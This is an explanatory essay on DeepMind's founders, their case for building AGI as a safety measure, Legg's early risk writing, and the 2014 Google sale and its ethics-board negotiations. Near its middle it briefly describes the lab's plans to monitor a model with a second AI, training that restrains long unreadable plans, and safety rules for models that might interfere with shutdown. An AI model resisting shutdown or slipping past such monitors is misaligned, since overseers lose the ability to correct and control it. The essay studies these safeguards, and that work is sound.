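# Google DeepMind's founders on safety as a reason to build AGI

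## DeepMind's founders and Shane Legg's early writing on AGI risk

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Legg, the company's chief scientist, had been writing about the danger of AGI since before the company existed. In June 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. The founders justified building what Legg ranked as most dangerous by arguing that people who worry about AGI should build it themselves, because whoever leads decides how much care to take. The strength of that argument depends largely on what exactly one is worried about.

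Legg, a New Zealander, trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before returning to university in 2003, according to a notice for one of his talks (estropico, 2009). In 2009 he met Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had earlier designed computer games, when both were researchers at University College London. Suleyman was a childhood friend of Hassabis and a "progressive activist", according to TIME's 2023 profile of Legg. They planned to develop AGI and then use it on humanity's other problems.

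Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is now a frontier lab, an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and its Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users, according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, in a restructuring that followed model delays and a series of prominent departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He is now the lab's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent, and Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and later joined Microsoft. Legg is still at Google DeepMind as chief AGI scientist.

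### The thesis and its measure of intelligence

Legg's doctoral thesis, which is mostly mathematical, was about superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human at most tasks. He wrote it in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had devised a theoretical agent called AIXI.

AIXI combines a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s with Hutter's method for choosing actions. Solomonoff's predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and combines their predictions of what comes next, giving shorter programs more weight. He proved that this converges very fast on the best possible predictions for any sequence with a computable probability distribution. AIXI uses the same weighted programs to forecast the results of each possible course of action, and takes the one with the highest expected reward. No agent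 can equal AIXI in every environment and beat it in at least one. AIXI can't be built because it needs infinite computing power, and Legg's *Machine super intelligence* (2008) uses it mainly as a theoretical tool for studying what very intelligent machines would be like.

To do that, Legg first needed to say what intelligence was. He collected the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had given and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a line that Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*, a textbook chapter, quotes from the thesis. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already turned the idea into a formula:

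Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to choose its next action from everything it has seen. μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum runs over all environments that a computer program could describe, with the total reward in each capped so that the sum stays finite. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ (its Kolmogorov complexity), so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description is weighted about a thousand times as heavily as one with a 20-bit description. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score. An agent scores well by collecting reward in very many environments, especially simple ones, and AIXI has the highest possible score.

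This sum does not depend on what the rewards are for. Suppose two environments are identical except that one rewards the agent for curing patients and the other rewards it for infecting them. A very capable agent does well in both, and both results raise its score. An agent with goals of its own could also collect every available reward for as long as doing so suited it, and it would score the same as an agent with no such goals. So one cannot infer from a high Υ that an agent's goals suit humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "orthogonality thesis" for the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But if two agents want incompatible things in a shared environment, the one with a much higher Υ will usually succeed. By Legg's definition, humans could therefore expect to lose a conflict with a superintelligence whose goals were incompatible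 with theirs.

Legg's thesis also identified limits on prediction algorithms. According to USI's notice of the defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), he showed that an algorithm's complexity limits its performance, so a simple algorithm cannot be extremely powerful. Very powerful algorithms exist, but because of Gödel's incompleteness results, nobody can prove that any particular algorithm is one of them. These theorems don't address safety, but they make it less likely that AGI would be a short formula that a mathematician could inspect beforehand.

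In the closing part, described in the notice as "a more speculative note", Legg considered whether highly intelligent machines might exist in the foreseeable future, what their arrival would signify, and whether models like AIXI could help people understand them. The abstract modestly presents this as a question of whether the topic deserves more study. It was an eccentric question for a computer scientist in 2008. Legg told TIME that when he brought up AGI and its risks with DeepMind job applicants, many found it "completely bonkers". He kept bringing it up to see how they would react.

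### The Halloween talk of 2009

On 31 October 2009, Legg presented this material to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, by Wood (2009), who attended, describes the last of Legg's 43 slides, a sketch of the field in the early 2020s.

Legg started from three assumptions. Desktop computers would commonly run at a petaflop, a million billion calculations per second. Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced what deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network, could do. And neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Legg had asked around about when this last one would happen, and the typical answer was well before 2020.

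It followed that many groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, and that some would get promising results and so gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which would be a thousand times faster than desktop machines. On Wood's reading, superintelligence might then appear suddenly and with unpredictable results, because an algorithm that was nearly human-level on a desktop would have a thousand times the computing power.

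The slide ended with Legg's expectation that there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by the early 2020s. In the 2000s, "Friendly AI" meant AI designed, ideally with proof, to remain safe for humanity however capable it became. Its supporters hoped to develop the theory first and then have all AI research adopt it, but Legg expected capable systems to arrive before the theory did. Wood considered two responses. Moving researchers from AGI to Friendly AI seemed very hard to him because people all over the world were working independently, and he thought it reckless to count on AGI taking longer.

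The details of the forecast were partly right. Supercomputers advanced on schedule, with Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, passing a thousand petaflops in 2022. Desktops lagged behind the forecast. The best consumer graphics card of that year managed less than a tenth of a petaflop at ordinary precision, though much more at the lower precision that neural networks tolerate. Deep belief networks fell out of use as other kinds of deep network overtook them, and the large language models that frontier labs now train owe little to any account of reward learning in the brain. But many groups did pursue AGI at once, and the promising ones got enormous computers.

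The line about Friendly AI has held up best. In 2023 Legg told TIME that his lab was using "a range of alignment techniques" for Gemini. Alignment means making AI systems behave as their creators intend. Legg added that there was nothing particularly different about these techniques, and that the lab might need more interesting ones a generation or two later. The techniques he described are practical methods of the sort every large lab uses, and none is guaranteed to work on systems much more capable than those it has been tried on.

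### The 2011 interview

Legg gave his fullest early statement on risk in June 2011, about a year after DeepMind was founded, on LessWrong, a blogging site with many readers who worried about AI. He was answering questions that a member of the site was emailing to experts to find out how seriously academics took the risk.

The first question was when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, assuming no war or other catastrophe interfered. Legg put the chance at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of 2011 he restated the forecast as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail to the right) with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. He described the prediction as unchanged, but if the curve starts at the end of 2011, it reaches 50% in about 2027 and 90% in about 2037, which is about 13 years earlier than the 90% date he gave in June. He also expected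 a "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could hold a conversation, caption images, play video games and move a robot arm, came fairly close to that in 2022, two or three years later than he predicted.

Asked what milestone would put human-level AI within five years, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. DeepMind began with the first of these abilities. Its first widely noticed system, in 2013, learned Atari games from screen pixels, but it had to learn each one from scratch.

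Legg's most quoted answer was to a question about the chance of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". He said that it depended on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually, and that technology would likely play a part, but that extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. He gave numbers only for extinction within a year: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

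Some press accounts later set the remark about eventual extinction beside the "number 1 risk" ranking, and the result reads as if Legg had predicted that AI would probably wipe out humanity. He hadn't. The "probably" belongs to the very long run and to technology in general, and the figure for AI is a range so wide that it mostly records his ignorance. It isn't even clear what the range is conditional on. The question stipulated badly done AI, and Legg may have been answering on that basis or may have been thinking of human-level AI however well someone built it. On the first reading his overall estimate of the danger would be lower than 5 to 50%, by however much he expected people to do the job well. Even the bottom of the range is an extraordinary number for a man to attach to his own company's goal, and it needs no help from a misquotation. (Prolonged suffering he thought quite unlikely.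 A superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of humans would do it "pretty efficiently".)

The interviewer then asked about a machine rewriting itself into something massively superhuman within hours, days or a few years, which many people on LessWrong feared. Legg thought it more likely that the humans who understood a human-level system would scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine would begin to improve itself only after that. He didn't know how fast things would go from there. It might be very fast, or extra computing power might bring such steeply diminishing returns that it couldn't happen at all.

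Legg expected a team of people to scale a machine from human-level to superhuman intelligence. They would have time to decide whether to go on, so their character would matter during the scaling. This makes the case for founding a careful company much stronger than if the machine made the jump on its own over a weekend, when its builders' character would matter only through what they had put into it beforehand.

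Legg was less comfortable about what other people would do. He said awareness of the risk was too low, but raising it "could well be a double edged sword". By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic", and an arms race could follow. He wanted much more money to go into reducing the risk but doubted that money alone would help, because the obstacle was cultural. He thought serious study would stay on the fringe until people believed that human-level AI might come within their lifetimes. But that same belief might also set off the arms race. Legg did not mention that a start-up might trigger one too, by showing others how well the technology could work.

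### What Legg has kept and what he has changed

Legg's forecast date has hardly changed. He told TIME that he first arrived at 2028 more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025), he again gave a 50% chance by 2028. He repeated the figure in a September 2026 interview with the Financial Times, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

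Legg still gives a 50% chance by 2028, but for a different target. In 2011 the figure was for human-level machine intelligence. Now it is for "minimal AGI", by which he means a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. For full AGI, which would cover everything that human minds are capable of, he gave a looser forecast on the podcast of within a decade, which looks like a later date for the harder target. His forecast has also shifted in the other direction. On a straight line between his 2011 figures for 2018 and 2028, about 45 of the 50 percentage points fall before September 2026. Someone who had kept that forecast and learned only that AGI had not yet arrived would now give it about a one in ten chance of arriving by 2028, while Legg still says one in two. The difference probably reflects both the lower bar and greater confidence after the progress of the past few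 years.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, announced the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived. Legg replied that this was premature, and that Astra did not seem to him to meet even OpenAI's own definition, which is about doing most economically valuable cognitive work.

Legg has become more hopeful about the technical problem of alignment. In 2011 he would give only a tenfold range for the risk of extinction. In 2023 he told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would have solved alignment by 2028. "It may not be as hard as we think," he said, and he complained that many pessimists had not updated their views in response to work that dealt with early difficulties, such as getting AI systems to understand human values. The 2023 forecast is about research, so it can't be compared directly with his earlier estimate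 of extinction risk. It also leaves a 30% chance that alignment will be unsolved in 2028, the year by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not.

Legg's tone in 2026 is more cautious. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports his warning that AI capabilities must not get ahead of safety controls. Legg directs the institute, a platform for essays and debate on AGI, with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. In their launch essay, the three list "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" among their concerns, though the institute states that its essays are not Google's official view. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival lab Anthropic, has proposed slowing the release of frontier models without pausing development. Legg told the Financial Times that this proposal was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering",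 but that the details still needed serious discussion.

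## The argument for building AGI in a careful scientific laboratory

DeepMind's founders gave their reasons for building AGI across various interviews, blog posts and comment threads. The argument below is a reconstruction that paraphrases what Legg and Hassabis said between 2008 and 2026.

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not DeepMind does.
2. Nobody can fully work out how to make AGI safe before there is a concrete design to study.
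3. Whoever leads decides how much care to take.
4. A scientifically minded laboratory will take more care than its rivals.
5. Its entry won't speed up or worsen the race enough to cancel the gain.

If all five claims are true, people who worry about AGI should build it. Legg argued for the first three before or soon after DeepMind began, and Hassabis has mostly argued for the fourth. The argument depends just as much on the fifth, but the founders discussed it later and with much less confidence.

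### Whether someone would have built it anyway

Legg believed AGI was coming because he expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades. He reached that conclusion in about 2001, he recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. Growth in both makes learning algorithms that can use them more valuable, so more people look for such algorithms. Better algorithms then make the computers and data more valuable, which attracts more investment. This process doesn't depend much on any particular company. At the Halloween talk that Wood attended in 2009, Legg expected many groups to be working on brain-like designs by the early 2020s.

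But few of those groups existed when DeepMind started. Legg described it on the podcast as "the first AGI company", and Hassabis, in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), recalled that in 2010 "nobody was talking about AI". The trend could still have drawn somebody in sooner or later, but with so few groups at the time, it supports a weaker claim than the founders needed. If someone will build AGI eventually, that is a reason to prepare. The case for getting there first depends on someone careless building it soon. The difference in timing could matter a lot. In a 2026 talk at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis said that his preferred route, a research facility like CERN, might have reached AGI ten years later.

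### Safety before or after the design

In the 2011 LessWrong interview, the questioner asked Legg whether it was important to make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue" because researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so they could hardly say how to make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that without a grounded understanding of AGI "an abstract analysis of the issues is going to be very shaky".

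Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had a similar doubt about the work of the Singularity Institute, the charity most closely associated with Friendly AI. In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, he saw a good chance that new tools for thinking about AGI would make that work moot before anyone had an AGI (GiveWell, 2011).

Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute (since renamed MIRI), gave the engineering case against waiting. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he compared AGI to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about a system's behavior choose a very different architecture from the one that would solve the problem with the least design effort. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge". If so, a laboratory that waits for the first workable design is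 likely to get a kluge and find that it should have started with a different architecture. One reader of Legg's interview objected more mildly that understanding AGI is not the same as trying to build it. The reader suggested that researchers could study a range of designs, check that the range was safe, and only then explore within it.

Both sides got something right. Safety researchers now spend much of their time looking inside large neural networks, testing them for dangerous abilities and training them on human judgments. Most of this work was impossible in 2008 because the networks didn't exist. Those networks also fit Muehlhauser's description of a kluge fairly well, since engineers produce them by training and can't guarantee what they will do. Legg's point justifies building systems to experiment on, but leading the field needs a further reason, because a concrete design need not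 be the most capable one in the world.

### Legg's exchange with Yudkowsky

Legg had given that further reason in 2008, in an argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder. In his blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published on 30 September, Yudkowsky (2008) described how in late 2002 he had looked back at his early plans for AI, realised what they would have done, and decided that he had to stop. He suspected that AGI developers fear losing to a rival much more than they fear killing everyone by mistake. He argued that even the best project available could fail, because he was "not being graded on a curve".

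Legg replied in the comments. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI, and he thought this was risky. He argued that people without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who worked in that order was unlikely to be first.

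A commenter called Vladimir answered that there was "no point in getting there faster" without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness and AGI can't be treated as separate problems. He thought Friendliness ruled out large parts of the space of possible AGI designs, so research on it was already a particular kind of AGI research. He compared the problem to a sheer blank wall that one either gets over or doesn't. Having little time doesn't change that, he argued, because there is no one to negotiate with.

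Legg maintained his position, arguing that Yudkowsky's group was one small group among many and that it was attempting a harder version of the problem while allowing itself fewer methods. Most AI researchers he talked to thought that AGI safety was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades, so he thought it might not be hard to do better than they would. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one "that will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. In summary, he wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because that was likely to be the one that mattered.

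Vladimir conceded part of this, saying that a plan with a known 1% chance of success would count as a Friendly design, though a poor one, and that people should use it if disaster was otherwise 99.9% probable. But he said Legg would have to know that his plan had that chance, and asked how Legg could tell that knowledge from wishful thinking.

The argument depends on whether a partial effort at safety reduces the danger. If it does, a somewhat more careful builder is worth having, and it matters a great deal who builds AGI first. If safety instead requires a minimum level of care that every project falls far short of, a careful builder gets the same result as a careless one. Experience with today's models favours Legg, since companies that work at safety can make them somewhat safer. That experience isn't decisive, because Yudkowsky was writing about machines much more capable than their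 makers, and nobody has yet had to control one.

### One project or several

Legg and Hassabis had quite different ideas about what kind of organisation should build the first AGI. Even if Legg was right that the first AGI matters most, that doesn't settle who should build it.

Legg described his plan in a 2009 blog post, *Funding safe AGI*, written before DeepMind existed. He had the impression that the Singularity Institute considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct system could be safe. Legg called this "betting on one horse", and a highly constrained one, and thought it would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams, dropping those that made no progress and adding new ones. General ideas about safety would develop in the background. Once a team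 began to make serious progress, the organisation would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Hassabis imagined "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center" concentrating entirely on safe superintelligence. Mallaby likens it to the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico and to the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*, where gifted children train for war. He calls the underlying idea, that AGI is safest if one project builds it without close rivals, the "singleton" scenario.

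Legg's plan works better when nobody knows which approach will succeed. But it leaves safety until late, when the leading team has most to lose by slowing down, and it relies on the parent organisation being able to make that team listen. Hassabis's plan removes the pressure to hurry, but only if everyone capable of building AGI joins the project or falls far behind it. That condition is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone will build AGI anyway, because if many groups can build it, a secluded project is just another competitor.

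The size of the lead matters for the claim that whoever leads decides how much care to take, because it limits how long the leader can spend on tests. A project with a five-year lead could spend two years on them and still finish first, whereas one with a three-month lead could spend perhaps two months.

### How much more care a scientific laboratory takes

Hassabis has said for years that AI should be developed scientifically. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told TIME, referring to an old Facebook motto, and he compared some people in the field to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, dates that interview to November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he wasn't reacting to its success. Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at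 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (2023) reports that in Toronto the next year he again called for the scientific method and rejected "the typical Silicon Valley thing".

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis explains to James Manyika what a careful scientific approach involves. He lists rigorous tests, careful claims about what systems can do, and an effort to foresee the indirect effects of releasing them. He also says researchers should study AI by experiment to learn its limits and risks, then design guardrails based on what they find. He contrasts this approach with a "hacker mentality" of building first, which he thinks has its place, but not with something so consequential.

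In *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (DeepMind, 2022), a March episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast*, the presenter Hannah Fry asked Hassabis whether the company had a responsibility to "hit pause" at any point. "Potentially," he said. He had always imagined that as systems entered the grey zone just before AGI, it might be best to pause and prove things about them mathematically, with help from the world's top scientific minds. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted, but it would happen at the end of the project. It answers Legg's chicken-and-egg problem, because by then there would be a design to prove things about. But if there is so much for the best mathematicians to do, it is odd to wait until AGI is close before asking them, and Hassabis didn't say how anyone would recognise the grey zone. When the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Legg about deciding in advance which capabilities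 should make a lab slow down, Legg thought it sensible but "quite a hard thing to do".

DeepMind's conduct around that time gives mixed evidence. In early 2022 it published Chinchilla, research showing that developers had been training many leading models inefficiently and could get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that an internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing this would be unethical, since it might help less scrupulous firms. One reason for going ahead was that "we weren't the only people to know". This applies the "someone will do it anyway" argument to a single paper, and a laboratory that applies it to every step will act as a careless one would, even if it discusses each decision carefully. On the other hand, DeepMind held back its chatbot, Sparrow, to work on features such as citing sources, and ChatGPT reached the public first.

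By 2026 the emphasis had changed. Hassabis told Fortune that he was very proud of "getting the shipping culture going" at Google and of taking calculated risks, while trying to stay rigorous about what the company released. At Stanford that year he said the labs were stuck in a prisoners' dilemma, where each party does better by defecting although all would do better by cooperating. Making a product safer delays its release, so a lab that skips the work gains an advantage. If he is right, a lab's scientific temperament may matter less than how close its competitors are.

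### What entry does to the race

Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. A careful lab that joins the race therefore does some harm, which has to be weighed against whatever good its care does.

Suppose that a rival, left to itself, would build AGI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A careful lab enters. It has a 30% chance of being first, and if it is first it will halve the risk, to 10%. The total risk is now

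0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

and the lab has done some good by entering. Now suppose that its entry also makes everyone hurry, which adds 4 percentage points of risk whoever wins:

0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 24% = 21%

The world would have been slightly safer if the careful lab had stayed out, even though it is just as careful as before. In general, entry pays only if

p × (r − c) > a

where p is the lab's chance of being first, r is the risk if the rival wins, c is the risk if the careful lab wins, and a is the risk that its entry adds for everyone. In the example the left side is 0.3 × 10, or 3 points, so the lab can afford to add anything less than 3.

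Yudkowsky in effect objects that r − c, the difference between the rival's risk and the careful lab's, is close to zero. If the rival's AGI carries a 99% risk and the careful lab's carries 98%, a 30% chance of winning reduces the overall risk by only 0.3 percentage points, and speeding up the race very slightly would outweigh that. Legg's position in 2008 was nearly the opposite. If "almost certainly" means a 95% risk and "only probably" means 60%, the same chance of winning reduces the risk by 10.5 points. So the argument works best for people who think that AGI will be terrible by default and that care helps a lot.

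A lab considering entry has to estimate all four quantities itself, and it has a stake in the answer. One commenter in the 2008 thread thought the argument for cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival was "not wrong" in itself, but went wrong when people used it in a biased way. Other founders can make the same calculation, each believing that theirs is the careful lab. If three labs enter as a result and each adds 4 points, they add 12 in total, which is more than the 10 points saved by a careful lab that is certain to win.

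The real value of a for DeepMind is unknown, but it isn't zero. Legg warned in 2011 of a possible arms race, and Google's purchase of DeepMind helped prompt the founding of OpenAI as a rival. Hassabis told Fortune that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, fired "the starting gun for the modern AI era, including things like OpenAI". OpenAI had already begun in 2015, but the match may still have encouraged its founders, who Hassabis says watched it.

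In 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg on his podcast what DeepMind's net effect had been on safety versus capabilities. "I don't know," Legg said. "It's hard to judge, actually." In DeepMind's favour, he mentioned that it had always had an AGI safety group, had published on the subject for years, and had lent a fringe field some credibility. When Patel pressed him about capabilities, he said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities", though perhaps only a bit. AlphaGo had changed some people's minds, he said, but ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that attracted a lot of investment to the field, was other people's work. He added that researchers about to publish something often find that somebody else has nearly the same result.

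That is a reasonable defence against the charge of acceleration, since a lab that brings discoveries forward by only a few months adds little risk. But it also weakens the case for founding the lab, because if others are always about to find the same thing, DeepMind could never have been far enough ahead to slow down for long.

### Safety, curiosity and ambition

The formula works the same way whatever the founders wanted, but their motives affect what a lab will do when being careful would mean losing the lead. Here, a person has a safety motive if they want to build AGI because they expect their own involvement to make its arrival safer. Someone with only that motive would be content to see an equally careful rival finish first, while an ambitious person would mind losing. They would also stop if they concluded that their own entry did more harm than good, while a curious person would want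 to carry on.

Hassabis has been open about both his curiosity and his ambition. He told Manyika that as a child he was "haunted" by the biggest questions about reality and consciousness, and he sees AI as the tool for answering them. At Stanford he said he would have found some way to work on AI "in academia or wherever" even if things hadn't worked out. He also told Fortune that DeepMind wanted to be the first company to build AGI. Safety seems to have shaped how he wanted to build AGI more than whether he wanted to build it. The case for a safety motive is stronger for Legg, who was writing about the danger before there was a company to defend. He has since led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety, according to TIME, and in his December 2023 talk *System Two Safety* he said he had been thinking about the subject for about 20 years.

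People often treat the sale to Google as a test case, because Hassabis turned down a higher bid from Facebook. One reason he gave TIME was that Google, unlike Facebook, was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines as part of the deal. TIME reports that the founders also wanted talent and computing power that they couldn't otherwise afford. In the Fortune interview, Hassabis said he cared about the mission, not the money, and thought Google would speed up progress towards AGI "mostly" because of its enormous computing power. Mallaby adds that Hassabis was tired of raising funds and had the impression that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

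These reasons are compatible, and together they make greed an unlikely explanation. They don't show that safety came first, because a founder who cared only about reaching AGI quickly would also have taken less money for more computers. The choice would have been much stronger evidence that safety came first if the bidder that accepted the red lines had offered less computing power.

DeepMind's safety research, especially its early work, is better evidence. Legg told Patel that the company made its first AGI safety hire around 2013, and that even he, having already published in the field, would only do the work part-time because he feared for his career. DeepMind had little commercial reason to pay for such work when few customers or regulators had heard of AGI.

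By 2025 the lab's safety work was much larger. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, summarise a long paper by the lab, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Against misuse, the lab plans to restrict access to dangerous capabilities and protect its models from theft. Against misalignment, the first step is telling good answers from bad ones, even when the answers draw on knowledge the human judges lack. The lab wants AI systems to help with this, for instance by debating each other's answers. It then trains the system on those judgments. In case the training fails, a second AI system monitors the first. If the monitor can't determine whether an action is safe, it blocks the action or flags it for review. Legg, who co-wrote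 the summary, leads a council inside the company that recommends safety measures. In September 2025 the lab extended its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to cover models that might interfere with people's attempts to shut them down.

A company that wanted only to sell AI would still do some safety work, because customers want systems that follow instructions. Legg doesn't draw a sharp line between work on safety and work on capabilities. He told Patel that a profoundly ethical AI would also have to be very capable, with a good model of the world and reliable reasoning, and agreed that this was partly "a capabilities thing". In 2017 he and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which showed that a program could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They meant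 it as a way to give AI goals that nobody can write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT.

Research that gives up some performance for safety is better evidence of motive. One example in the 2025 summary is MONA, a training method that rewards a system only for short-term results, while an overseer judges whether each step makes sense for the longer term. MONA is meant to keep the system from carrying out long plans that people can't follow, but it may also keep the system from finding some plans that work better.

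## The 2014 sale to Google and the search for independent oversight

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, they gave up the final say over how much care to take with AGI. The reported price ranged from $400 million to $650 million. Google promised the founders that it would set up an ethics and safety board and that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance. The founders spent much of the next seven years trying to get stronger safeguards.

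### The terms of the sale

According to Transformer, the promise about military use was that nothing that came out of DeepMind would serve "military or intelligence purposes", a phrase broad enough to cover logistics and code-breaking as well as weapons. In 2025 Perrigo put it to Hassabis that he had signed a contract with Google ruling out military use, and Hassabis didn't dispute it.

Google's promise of an ethics board became public at once, but nobody explained what the board was for. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what worried DeepMind enough to insist on one. They couldn't tell whether it was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction.

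Five years after the sale, The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement reportedly gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created, whenever that happened, and prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. The account of the board's powers rests on one unnamed person familiar with the deal, and 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates* summarises it. The board members' names were secret, though all three founders were rumoured to be among them. Neither company has published the agreement.

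If the source was right, Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for an AGI company without getting control of the AGI. That would be a remarkable concession, but it would be hard to enforce because Google would own the computers that the system ran on. Control would also depend on Google and DeepMind agreeing that the system was AGI, and in 2026 Legg and OpenAI's president couldn't agree on whether GPT-6 Astra was.

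### The meeting at SpaceX

Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, hosted a meeting of the ethics board at the rocket company in August 2015, but the board reached no agreement, according to Mallaby (2026) in *The Infinity Machine*. Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale, and in December 2015 he helped launch OpenAI as a rival.

The meeting probably didn't cause this, because Musk was already hearing proposals for a competitor. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, sent him an email that became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman wrote that stopping AI development was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. Fortune likewise traces OpenAI's founding to Musk's reaction to the sale.

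Altman was making the same argument as DeepMind's founders, with Google as the careless rival. His email also points to a practical problem with outside oversight of AGI. In 2015, few people both understood AGI well enough to judge a laboratory's work and worried about it enough to give up their time, and those people were the most likely to conclude that they should build AGI themselves.

Accounts of the board after that aren't quite consistent. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) cites the Guardian as saying that the board convened in early 2016 and that its members and topics of discussion remained a mystery. Either the Guardian didn't count the SpaceX meeting or DeepMind had started again with different people.

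In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit called Ethics & Society, which the Guardian said was not the promised board. Legassick and Harding (2017) announced it in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, writing that technologists "must take responsibility for the ethical and social impact of their work". The unit could study that impact and invite outsiders to comment, but it had no say over who would control AGI.

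### Project Mario

From 2015 to 2019 the founders negotiated with Google over a new legal structure for DeepMind, under the code name Project Mario. The name, the sums of money and most of the detail come from Mallaby. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) points out that Hassabis cooperated with Mallaby at length, so this account largely gives the founders' side.

The mildest design was the 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three independents and three from Alphabet, the new holding company Google had created in 2015 to own its businesses. Five votes made a majority, so neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have won a contested vote without two of the independents. It counts in the founders' favour that they offered to let other people outvote them, because someone who only wanted to be free of Google would have asked for a majority.

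But Alphabet would still have owned the company and held all the shareholder votes, and British law lets shareholders dismiss a director by a simple majority. Unless the company's rules prevented this, Alphabet could have removed the independent directors whenever it wanted. Under the plan, which never took effect, Alphabet would have paid all of DeepMind's bills in return for a third of the board seats.

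A more drastic plan was to leave Google and set up a company limited by guarantee. This British legal form, common among charities, has no shares, so nobody can buy control of the company. Its members normally choose the directors and promise a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it fails. Google would have had no vote in the new company, but it could have kept everything it already owned, including DeepMind's code and patents.

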